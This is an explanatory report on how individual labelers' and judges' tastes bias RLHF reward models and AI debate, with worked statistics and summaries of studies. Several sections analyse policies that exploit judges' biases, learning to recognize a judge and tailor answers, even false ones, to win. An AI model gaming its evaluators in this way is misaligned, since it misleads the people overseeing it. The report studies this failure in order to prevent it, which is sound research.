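# Overfitting to individual human labelers and judges in AI training

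## How human judgments train a model, and what a labeler's idiosyncrasy is

Companies that build language models train them partly on human judgments. A labeler (or "annotator") reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like it. Labelers stand in for a much larger public, but they have their own tastes. In statistics, overfitting means fitting the accidents of a sample instead of the pattern in the population it came from. Here the sample is the group of labelers, and the model learns what they like, including things the rest of the public would not endorse.

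The same worry applies to debate, a proposed training method in which two AI models argue and a judge, human or AI, decides who won. If the same few judges are used throughout training, the debaters might learn to recognize each one and tailor their arguments to whoever is judging, even though nobody tells them who it is. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, but existing evidence addresses parts of the question.

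### From comparisons to a policy

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a labeler would prefer. Third, they train the first model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on web text, but it is the part that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to write down, where personal taste can have the most influence.

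Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book), give an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on many models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that recent sources are worth checking. The labeler preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record why. That answer is more accurate, but also longer and more cautious, so a labeler who cared only about length would have made the same choice. Lambert adds that a win is relative, since both answers may be wrong, and that developers often ask for a graded preference on a scale of five or eight points and then reduce it to a win or loss.

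To turn wins and losses into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer to a prompt *x* has a score *r*, and the probability that a labeler prefers answer *A* to answer *B* depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a three-point lead gives 95 percent. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these probabilities, so a single score means nothing by itself. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to minimize the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). The penalty for a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. *From Approximation to Emergence*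 (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions that the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the labeler was actually using. For example, if the labeler favored longer answers, the model learns to give longer answers higher scores.

The formula has no term for the person who chose. Liu and colleagues point out that it therefore treats all labelers as sharing one preference mechanism, and that ignoring their differences can bias the estimated reward. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) object that current techniques treat disagreement between people as noise, so the majority's preference prevails.

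A minority's preference can also determine which answers the reward model favors, if the other labelers are indifferent. Suppose four people label pairs of answers that differ only in vocabulary. Three choose at random, and the fourth picks the answer with technical vocabulary 90 percent of the time. Together they choose the technical answer 60 percent of the time, so the best-fitting reward model scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, which is a mild preference that none of the four has.

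It need not stay mild. In the last step of RLHF, the policy's training maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref the starting model, D_KL a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, and τ the weight of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy trained only to raise the score tends to exploit its flaws. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*/τ) and rescales. With τ at an illustrative 0.1, a lead of 0.4 points multiplies the odds of the technical answer by about 58. A model that initially wrote technical and plain answers equally often would then write technical ones 98 percent of the time. Actual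 training only approximates this solution, but the arithmetic shows how a preference that is barely visible in the labels can dominate the output.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method known as direct preference optimization. It uses the same formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the method also has the same aggregation problem, because it contains no theory of whose preferences count.

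### Debate

RLHF depends on labelers who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions where labelers can't do this. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and the judge's verdict is the reward that trains each agent to maximize its own chance of winning.

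Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of any of this alone, but can follow each step. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. They also raise the worry that training an AI to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. They answer that the opponent has every incentive to expose the deception.

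That answer works better against false statements than against a judge's tastes. Bob can refute a false statement about passports, but if the judge likes technical vocabulary, he can at best warn the judge about it, and it is easier to use more of it himself. Competition may then push both debaters toward the judge's taste, and a debater may win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which is called "judge hacking". Irving and colleagues expected judges to differ in ability, and suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges or giving the better ones more weight. Their one experiment used a single image classifier as the judge, trained in advance and then held fixed, so it could not show any effect of differences between judges.

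### Two routes from a judgment to the policy

A human judgment can train the policy directly, by serving as the reward for a debate or an answer. It can also help train a reward model, which learns from a limited number of human judgments and then scores everything else. Debate can use both methods. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a reward model to judge most debates and people to judge enough of them to train and check the model.

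The route affects what a policy can learn about individuals. A reward model that receives only the question and the answer returns the same score whoever might have been judging. It has blended the labelers' tastes before the policy is trained on its scores, as in the example of the four people. On the direct route, the policy's rewards can differ between judges because the same debate can win before one and lose before another.

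Some reward models do receive information about the labeler. Liu and colleagues describe personalized reward models that take it as an input, so that the score varies from person to person by design. A reward model can also get this information indirectly, when labelers write their own prompts. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, which Lambert reproduces, the labeler converses with the model and then chooses between two replies. The prompt's spelling, subject or tone then reflects the person who will judge the answer. A reward model could learn to favor technical answers to prompts written in a certain way without ever receiving the labeler's name. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and label the answers. His concern is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering its user, but the arrangement also affects whether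 a model can recognize the labeler.

### Four reasons why a label departs from what people would endorse

The labeler who likes technical vocabulary has an idiosyncrasy: a stable preference that departs from the average of the population they stand for. A label can go astray for other reasons. Casper and colleagues criticize the usual model of feedback, in which one human with fixed desires responds to examples with some noise, and propose a fuller one with many humans whose behavior varies with time and context. A simple sum keeps the sources of variation apart. Write the value that labeler *j* places on answer *y* at time *t* as

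$$s_{j,t}(y) = q(y) + b(y) + d_j(y) + c_{j,t}(y) + \varepsilon$$

where *q* is the value that people in general would endorse on careful reflection.

The term *b* is shared bias, an error that most judges make in the same direction. If nearly everyone mistakes technical vocabulary for expertise, that error is part of *b* rather than one labeler's idiosyncrasy. Lambert lists several biases common in preference data, including favoring long answers, favoring certain formatting, and giving too much weight to an answer's opening words. Hiring more labelers does not reduce *b*, because the new ones share it.

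The idiosyncrasy is *d_j*. By definition it averages to zero over the whole population, so adding people reduces it. Asking the same person again does not, since a labeler who likes technical vocabulary today will still like it tomorrow. Repeating a question can reveal random error, ε, because a tired labeler who clicks on the wrong answer will probably get it right the second time. The remaining term, *c*, covers change in one person over time. A labeler who likes technical vocabulary at first may grow weary of it after months of reading it. Repeating questions within a single afternoon would miss this change and make the preference look permanent.

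One common correction for differences between labelers accounts only for how consistently each person chooses. Several of the models that Liu and colleagues review give each labeler a reliability parameter, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. A low value describes someone who chooses almost at random, but no value describes someone who consistently prefers something that others do not. Agreement rates also combine several effects, since idiosyncrasy, carelessness and drift all lower them and shared bias raises them. Casper and colleagues cite rates between 63 and 77 percent from three well-known RLHF projects, for labelers compared with each other or with the researchers.

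### Pool fitting and judge-specific targeting

A policy can learn labelers' idiosyncrasies in two ways, and much of the later evidence concerns only one of them. In pool fitting, the policy learns a single behavior that suits the average taste of the training pool better than that of other people. In the notation above, *d_j* averages to zero over the population but seldom over four or even forty people, and training rewards the policy for fitting the remaining average. The model from the earlier example, for instance, writes technical prose for everyone. Held-out judges, whose verdicts were not used in training, would reveal the problem because they would like its answers less on average.

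Judge-specific targeting means adapting behavior to what each judge rewards. A policy that had learned to do this would write technical prose when the fourth labeler was judging and plain prose for labelers who preferred it.

Ordinary training is enough to produce pool fitting, because it reinforces any single habit that earns high reward on average. Targeting has three further requirements. The rewards must differ from judge to judge, which a blended reward model prevents. The policy's input must also contain a cue, meaning any information about who is judging; without one, the policy can do no better than suit the judges on average. Finally, the policy must learn which taste goes with each cue from that judge's verdicts alone. If ten judges see equal numbers of debates, the policy has only a tenth of the data from which to learn each judge's taste, and those verdicts contain random error.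 A persistent pool, in which the same judges return throughout training, makes this learning possible in principle by supplying repeated examples of each judge's verdicts.

Agents could get cues from their memory of earlier debates. Irving and colleagues considered this possibility and argued that it would not change optimal play, because in a repeated zero-sum game a strategy that treats each round separately does at least as well. The argument depends on each debate being an independent game. That assumption is weaker when the same judge returns with stable tastes, because the verdict in one debate is then evidence about how to win the next.

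### When an idiosyncrasy counts as an error

So far, this report has used the word "error" as if labels had one agreed purpose. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that they do not, and distinguishes three roles a labeler may fill.

Under the extension model, labelers apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. A taste that the designers do not share is then a mistake, and the designers may overrule it. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Under the evidence model, labelers supply information that the designers lack. If the information concerns a fact, such as the correct dose of a medication, a labeler's liking for technical vocabulary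 can only make the labels less accurate. If it concerns what a community thinks, the same liking is legitimate data, and the fault lies in a pool that contains too many or too few people who share it. Under the authority model, labelers are like a small legislature whose choices bind the developer because its members represent the public. A labeler's unusual taste then counts as a vote, and it would be wrong to discard it as noise.

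Coyne recommends the extension model, perhaps mixed with evidence, for questions of style; the evidence model for factual accuracy and for what a community finds offensive; and the authority model for political controversy. Developers seldom tell labelers which role they have. InstructGPT's instructions used the criteria "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose sense of those words applied, and Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains the low agreement rates. Some apparent idiosyncrasies may therefore come from labelers interpreting the task differently.

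The purpose of a judgment is clearer in debate, where the judge must reward the most useful true statement. The judgment is evidence about a fact, so it is an error for any judge to award a win because of the debater's vocabulary. Targeting a particular judge is hard to defend under any of the three models. A user who likes technical prose may be glad to get it, but a judge decides on behalf of other people, and a policy that wins by suiting the judge has learned nothing about what those people would endorse.

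## Theory: what a small pool of judges teaches, and when recognizing a judge pays

Pool fitting requires no recognition of anyone, so it is the easier of the two problems to derive. Imagine that each judge gives a long answer a few points more, or fewer, than a short answer of equal quality. Judge *j*'s score for length on the *k*-th occasion is then

$$s_{jk} = \mu + d_j + \varepsilon_{jk}$$

where μ is the population's average taste for length, including any shared bias, and *d_j* and ε are the judge's idiosyncrasy and random error, as before. The formula ignores change over time. If developers draw *m* judges at random and collect *n* scores from each, the average of all the scores misses μ by an amount whose variance is

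$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{mn}$$

Both terms shrink as the pool grows, but only the noise term shrinks when each judge gives more scores. Suppose personal taste has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. If ten judges give ten scores each, their average is typically off by 0.19 points. With a thousand scores each, the error falls to 0.16 and goes no lower, because averaging ten people's tastes leaves a typical error of 0.5/√10, or 0.16. With 40 judges, this floor is 0.08.

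The same holds for wins and losses. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that if a fraction *p* of the population prefers an answer and every label comes from a newly drawn person, the observed fraction has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m* after *m* labels. When opinion is evenly divided, the fraction observed from a thousand people is typically within 1.6 percentage points of the true one. If ten people with fixed opinions each labeled the same question a hundred times, the thousand labels would contain only ten independent opinions, and the typical error would be 16 points.

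Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a related result for reward models. They bounded the gap between a model's error on its training comparisons and its error on the whole population. Apart from constants, and for a large number of raters *m*, their bound behaves like

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{V}(\ell \mid H)]}{n} + \mathbb{V}(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid H])\right)}$$

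where ℓ is the error on one comparison and *H* is the rater who made it. Extra comparisons per rater reduce the effect of variation within a rater's own comparisons but not the effect of variation between raters. For a fixed budget of comparisons, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. An upper bound does not prove that the error persists, but the simple average above shows why it would.

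All this assumes that judges have stable individual tastes. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, studied the opposite case, in which all labelers apply one true rule and differ at most in how reliably they apply it. In the simplest version, where labelers are equally reliable, the error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the total number of labels, regardless of who provided them. The assumption of one true rule suits questions of fact better than questions of style.

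Ordinary preference data may not show which assumption is right. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two answers cannot separate stable disagreement from noise on a given question. An even split may mean that everyone chooses at random, that half always choose one answer and half the other, or that everyone considers the answers equal but the interface forces a choice.

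Asking the same person twice resolves part of the ambiguity. Two different people disagree more often than one person contradicts himself, and the gap depends only on stable differences between people. Suppose a population has the same mix as the four labelers described earlier, three of whom chose at random while the fourth picked the technical answer 90 percent of the time. Two randomly drawn people would disagree 48 percent of the time, and one person asked twice would give different answers 42 percent of the time. The 6-point gap comes entirely from the people who like technical vocabulary. Saravanan and colleagues tested their theorems only on synthetic data. The theorems also assume that a person's second answer is independent of the first once that person's taste is fixed, so someone who remembered the first answer would look more consistent than he is.

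### How training magnifies a small offset

An offset of 0.16 points is hard to notice in the labels. If the public is indifferent to length, a pool with that offset picks the longer answer only about 54 percent of the time. Training amplifies this preference. Under the penalized objective from the previous section, it multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(offset/τ), where the typical offset is σ_d/√*m*. (This treats the fitted reward as the average of the judges' scores, which is approximately right for tastes this weak.) At τ = 0.1, a policy that started with equal shares of long and short answers would write long ones 83 percent of the time after training on ten judges, and 69 percent after training on 40. If the ten judges happened to prefer short answers instead, it would write short ones 83 percent of the time. Halving τ to 0.05 raises the figure for 40 judges to 83 percent, so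 halving the penalty cancels the benefit of quadrupling the pool.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general rule. They were studying agreement with users' false beliefs, but their theorem covers any measurable behavior *g*. Training changes its average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; e^{r/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]}$$

with both quantities computed over the starting model's answers. When the penalty is strong, this is roughly Cov(*g*, *r*)/τ, and a behavior becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that do not. Under weaker penalties, a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate and even reverse the direction of the change. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and that they caused the policy's behavior to drift in every configuration.

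The change also depends on how often the starting model already shows the behavior. With the same ten judges and τ = 0.1, a model that starts out writing long answers 1 percent of the time would reach only about 5 percent. The judges' preference for something the model almost never writes may therefore have little effect until optimization becomes much stronger.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in best-of-*N* selection, where the model writes *N* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so even a small offset decides between answers that are otherwise equal. If the offset favors long answers, and each of four candidates is equally likely to be long or short, the selected answer is long 94 percent of the time. Real candidates also differ in quality, so a small offset changes the choice only when they are nearly tied.

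Judges also have tastes in things other than length. Suppose there are 25 independent stylistic choices, on each of which the public is indifferent on average and individuals vary by 0.5 points. A policy that always makes the choice a ten-judge pool prefers scores about 3 points higher with that pool, on average, than a policy that always makes the opposite choice, even though the public has no preference between the two policies. None of the pool's 25 offsets would stand out in the data.

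### When recognizing a judge pays

A policy that writes one way for everyone loses some debates that it could have won in another style. Consider a debater that can argue in a technical or a plain style, against an opponent that never changes. The judges fall into two equal camps. Each style wins 65 percent of debates before the camp that likes it and 45 percent before the other camp, so using one style for everyone wins 55 percent, as does any random mixture of the two. If a cue identifies the camp correctly with probability *q*, matching the style to the cue wins

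$$0.65\,q + 0.45\,(1-q) = 0.45 + 0.20\,q$$

of debates. A cue that is right half the time is worthless and leaves the debater at 55 percent. One that is right three-quarters of the time raises the rate to 60 percent, and a perfect cue raises it to 65.

Barreto and colleagues describe the same advantage as a game. A player picks one of two answers, and then a randomly drawn user accepts or rejects it. The best the player can do is to pick the answer that is more popular overall. If the player sees the user before picking, the expected reward is at least as high:

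$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_H,\, 1-z_H)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[z_H],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z_H]\big)$$

where *z_H* is the probability that user *H* prefers the first answer. When 51 percent of users always prefer one answer and 49 percent the other, picking blind satisfies 51 percent of them and picking second can satisfy everyone. Barreto and colleagues use this to argue for reward models that adapt to each user. In debate training, the same inequality means that a debater can earn more reward by recognizing its judges.

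A debater gains nothing by telling judges apart when they all favor the same style, even if some favor it more strongly. If technical prose won 65 percent of the time before one camp of judges and 58 percent before the other, while plain prose won 50 percent before both, the best policy would be to write technically for everyone.

A larger pool does not reduce this incentive. In the earlier example, judges' taste for length has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the population is indifferent on average. A policy that can recognize each judge and learn what that judge likes gains an average of 0.40 points per answer over the opposite length, whatever the size of the pool. A policy with one habit for the whole pool gains 0.13 points if the pool has ten judges and 0.06 if it has 40.

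Win rates may not reveal any of this, because if both debaters learn to match the judge's style, their gains cancel and each still wins half the time.

### Cues, and what happens without them

The two-camp calculation applies even when the debater doesn't know the judge's name. Suppose judges who like technical prose ask a follow-up question in 75 percent of debates, and the others ask one in 25 percent. A debater that reads the question before making its final statement then has a cue with *q* = 0.75.

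Ordinary training can teach a model to change its style depending on whether the judge has asked a question. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a policy that chooses each token (a word or part of a word) based on all the text so far. Training makes the choices that led to a win more likely after that text and after similar text. When the judge has asked a question, technical statements win 60 percent of debates and plain ones 50 percent, and the figures are reversed when the judge has not. The updates therefore push the policy toward technical prose after a question and toward plain prose otherwise. The policy learns this habit, which targets the two camps of judges, without any representation of a judge.

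Targeting becomes impossible if the policy's input has the same distribution for every judge. Let *P*(*x* | *j*) be the probability that the policy receives input *x* when judge *j* presides. The probability that it produces output *y* before that judge is

$$P(y \mid j) = \sum_x P(x \mid j)\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

If *P*(*x* | *j*) is the same for all judges, the right-hand side does not depend on *j*, so the policy produces the same distribution of outputs for every judge. Its expected reward then depends only on the judges' average verdict on each output.

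The condition is harder to meet than it may appear, because the input *x* includes everything the model reads before it finishes, such as the judge's questions, stored notes from earlier debates, and the topic, which is a cue if judges specialize. It also includes the opponent's statements, which can pass on a cue that only the opponent received.

The proof also assumes a fixed policy. If one judge decided all of Monday's debates and another all of Tuesday's, the training updates could shift the policy toward the preferences of the most recent judge. The policy would then behave differently before the two judges, even with nothing in its input to identify them. Shuffling the judges would prevent this.

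When the condition nearly holds, the gain from targeting is small. In the two-camp example, targeting can add 0.2 points of win rate for each percentage point by which the accuracy of the best possible guess at the camp exceeds 50 percent. If no method could guess the camp correctly from the input more than 52 percent of the time, targeting would add at most 0.4 points.

### How many verdicts each judge supplies

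For a fixed number of debates, a smaller pool gives the policy more verdicts from each judge to learn from. Over 10,000 debates, each judge supplies 1,000 verdicts in a pool of ten, but only ten in a pool of 1,000. The table shows how clearly a 20-point preference for one style would stand out from the noise if the debater used each style half the time. Its figures are based on win rates close to 50 percent, where the noise is greatest.

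| Judges in the pool | Verdicts per judge | Verdicts per style | Standard error of the difference | 20-point preference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 3.2 points | 6.3 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 | 7.1 points | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 31.6 points | 0.6 |

Training updates a policy whether or not the difference between styles is statistically significant. The ratios indicate how often the accumulated verdicts would push the policy the wrong way. A judge's record would favor the wrong style about once in 400 cases with 100 verdicts per style, and about once in four with five per style. Halving the strength of a preference quadruples the number of verdicts needed for the same ratio. Early verdicts also become less useful as the policy changes, because they concern arguments it no longer produces.

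In the extreme case, a new judge decides each debate and never returns. Each judge then supplies only one verdict, and Saravanan and colleagues showed that a single forced choice is not enough to distinguish a stable taste from a random one.

These counts overstate the data a policy needs if judges resemble one another. In the two-camp example, 1,000 judges supply only ten verdicts each, but each camp supplies 5,000. A policy can learn from all 5,000 if the members of a camp give similar cues, as they did with follow-up questions. Simulations by Barreto and colleagues suggest that a model can learn one person's taste quickly once it has learned which tastes are common. Each of their simulated raters liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Their reward model first learned a set of features from many raters, then adapted to a new rater from 30 comparisons,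 because it only had to estimate how much that person valued each feature. Real people's tastes may not vary in such a simple way. Still, a persistent pool matters most for tastes and cues that belong to one person, since a policy could learn to target recognizable groups even if no judge ever returned.

### What a reward model blends, and what it lets through

The calculations for debate assumed that each judge's verdict rewards the policy directly. A reward model that sees only the prompt *x* and the answers learns instead to predict

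$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_j P(j \mid x)\,P_j(A \succ B \mid x)$$

where *P*(*j* | *x*) is the probability that labeler *j* labeled that prompt. If developers assign prompts to labelers at random, this probability is the same for every prompt, and the model learns one blend of everyone's choices.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity, or the day of the week if it affects his mood. The paper proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to labels with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The resulting blend of preferences is not an average of what people value, because Borda count reflects how often people prefer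 an answer and ignores how much they care.

They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers a response's value by 1 point for 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20 percent. The mention adds 1.2 points on average, but responses that include it lose 80 percent of comparisons, so training removes it.

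Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified conditions under which the ranking does match average value, chiefly that people's deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. But in general, no algorithm can recover average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that two labelers and two answers are enough for the estimate to be arbitrarily far off. If one answer wins 60 percent of the time, both labelers may prefer it by 0.4 points. The win rate is also 60 percent if one labeler prefers it by 10 points and the other prefers its rival by 1.4, but then the average preference is 4.3 points. Borda count also gives labelers an incentive to misreport their preferences, and each labeler in a pool of ten has a tenth of the vote.

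Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in real data using HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts written to elicit harm. The rate was 52 percent after training on the helpfulness labels and 4 percent after training on the harmlessness labels. Training on both gave a rate of 25 percent, so the combined model applied a standard that matched neither group of labels.

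They also trained a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the text itself accounted for 53 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the combined data, compared with 89 and 77 percent when it was trained on the separate halves. The lower figure revealed the mixture even though the training data didn't identify which half each pair came from. In another version, judging answers by the low end of their predicted distribution reduced the rate of harmful choices from 32 to 13 percent. The hidden context in this experiment was the raters' instructions, which probably differed far more than two people's tastes in prose do. The experiment is good evidence that reward models blend conflicting standards, but it doesn't measure how much individual labelers contribute.

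The blending does not hide individual labelers' preferences when the prompt predicts who labeled it. Suppose one group of labelers picks the technical answer 80 percent of the time and an equally large group picks it 20 percent of the time. Averaged over all prompts, the reward model learns no preference. But if labelers write their own prompts, and 75 percent of prompts with jargon come from the technical group, technical answers win 65 percent of the comparisons on those prompts. The reward model then scores technical answers about 0.6 points higher on those prompts, and at τ = 0.1 a policy that started with no preference would write them more than 99 percent of the time. If three-quarters of the remaining prompts came from the other group, the policy would write plain answers to them just as reliably. In debate, a reward model that reads the judge's questions as part of the transcript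 could learn individual judges' preferences in the same way.

Removing names from the data does not always prevent individual tastes from being recovered either. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a toy experiment in which a model designed for two annotators recovered each one's preferences from comparisons with no annotator labels. This is compatible with the proof by Saravanan and colleagues, which considers each question separately and assumes no particular formula for how people choose, because the toy model had the correct formula and number of annotators built in. Even when both tastes have been recovered, a policy still needs a cue to identify which one the current judge has.

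### Biased judges in a formal model of debate

The calculations so far treat a debate as a choice of style. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modeled the arguments themselves. In their model, two debaters know the true state of the world, a long list of features. Each gives a numerical answer to a question about it, then they take turns revealing features, up to a fixed number. The judge starts with a prior, a probability for each possible state of the world, and updates it as features are revealed. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief gets the larger reward.

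Kovařík and Carey proved that a debater's best answers are exactly those within the range of final beliefs that optimal arguments can produce. Debaters do best by predicting what the judge will finally believe, and truth matters only insofar as it determines that belief. The final belief is correct if one debater has time to reveal every relevant feature, but if the debate is even one feature too short, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

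They leave the case of a biased judge to future work. They suggest replacing the correct prior with a wrong one and calculating the rewards from the resulting belief. They prove no theorem about this case, but they remark that failures which otherwise occur only in worst-case worlds might become normal with a biased judge.

Their analysis of independent evidence makes one consequence easy to derive. There, the judge estimates how likely some claim is to be true, and the log-odds of the final belief are a simple sum:

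$$\text{final log-odds} = p_0 + E_{\text{for}} - E_{\text{against}}$$

Here *p*₀ is the judge's starting point and the other terms are the strength of the evidence that each side reveals. Suppose two judges weigh evidence identically, but one is biased and starts out one point more inclined to believe the claim. If the best answer before the unbiased judge is 50 percent, it is 73 percent before the biased one. A debater that could tell them apart would give each judge a different answer to the same factual question, and if 50 percent is correct, the 73 percent that wins before the biased judge is false. A longer debate does not remove the one-point shift, because the features in this version are only evidence about the claim. A wrong starting point does no harm when the features settle the question completely and a debater can reveal them all.

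The model can represent a judge's mistaken beliefs but not a judge's liking for technical vocabulary, because debaters can only reveal true features and the judge responds only to their content. In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey suggest including more of the judge's characteristics by treating the judge as a parameter of the game that determines, among other things, which arguments are permitted and how debaters are rewarded. Changing the judge then changes the game, even if the question stays the same. If debaters can recognize the judge, that judge's earlier verdicts help them find out which game they are in.

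## Evidence from annotation records: are labelers consistent, and can a model tell them apart?

A debater can tailor its arguments to individual judges only if each judge's tastes stay much the same across debates and the debater can tell the judges apart from its input. Researchers can check both conditions without running a debate, because some datasets record who gave each label.

### How well a model can imitate one labeler

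In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied two English datasets. In each, four labelers worked on the same items and wrote a short explanation of every decision. In VariErr NLI, labelers decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other dataset, they score how closely two questions paraphrase each other, from −5 to 5.

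Of the four VariErr labelers, one chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. On a scale where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between pairs of labelers ranged from 0.31 to 0.41. Their writing also differed. One wrote the longest explanations, and another used the first person and words like "might" most often. To test whether these differences in writing were accidental, Chen and colleagues shuffled the four names within each item 5,000 times, leaving the texts unchanged. The differences between the real labelers were much larger than those in the shuffled data.

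They then trained a separate adapter to imitate each labeler, using hundreds of that person's labels and explanations. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a language model that otherwise stays fixed. Some adapters went through a second round of training on pairs of answers to the same item, with the target labeler's answer marked as preferred and another labeler's as rejected. On VariErr the two answers always had the same label, so this round mainly taught the adapter how the person explained a decision.

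The table gives results for Qwen3, a model with 4 billion parameters. The last two rows show the average probability that a separate classifier assigned to the right labeler when given 20 imitations of that labeler at once.

| Measure (percent) | Labeler's code only | Prompt with 50 examples and a profile | Separate adapter | Adapter after second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr: same label as the person | 47.2 | 54.5 | 63.8 | 62.7 |
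| Paraphrase: same score as the person | 29.2 | 41.5 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| VariErr: recognizable as the person | 23.9 | 49.4 | 84.5 | 86.7 |
| Paraphrase: recognizable as the person | 24.8 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 96.4 |

The adapters reproduced people's ways of explaining better than their decisions. The most common label made up about 52 percent of all VariErr labels, so a model that always chose it would match a labeler roughly half the time. The Qwen3 adapters beat that by about 12 points, but adapters for a smaller Llama model matched only 51 percent of labels. Some of Qwen3's gain probably came from learning the task, which is the same for everyone, rather than the individual labeler.

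Debate training would be a harder setting. Chen and colleagues also trained one shared adapter on everyone's data, with the labeler's code as part of its input, but its imitations of the four people were much less distinct. A debater resembles this shared adapter because a single policy faces all the judges.

### The same person, the same text, a different rating

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that labelers have stable preferences to imitate. They looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a collection of feedback on many models, 20 percent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, but the median labeler's rate was 56 percent. The figures can differ this much only if people who contributed many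 pairs were far more consistent than the rest, or if the median excludes people with no inconsistent pairs.

The second dataset was PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. Some pairs of similar prompts differ in ways that should affect the rating, so the best evidence comes from 281 cases in which one person rated two prompts with the same meaning. The two ratings were within 15 points in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One labeler gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

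PRISM also contains cases where the same person rated the same reply more than once. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases, all selected because the ratings disagreed. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no opinion on the matter, and 14 to opinions formed on the spot, which could differ the next time. Because of how they were selected, these cases show how large an inconsistency can be but not how often one occurs.

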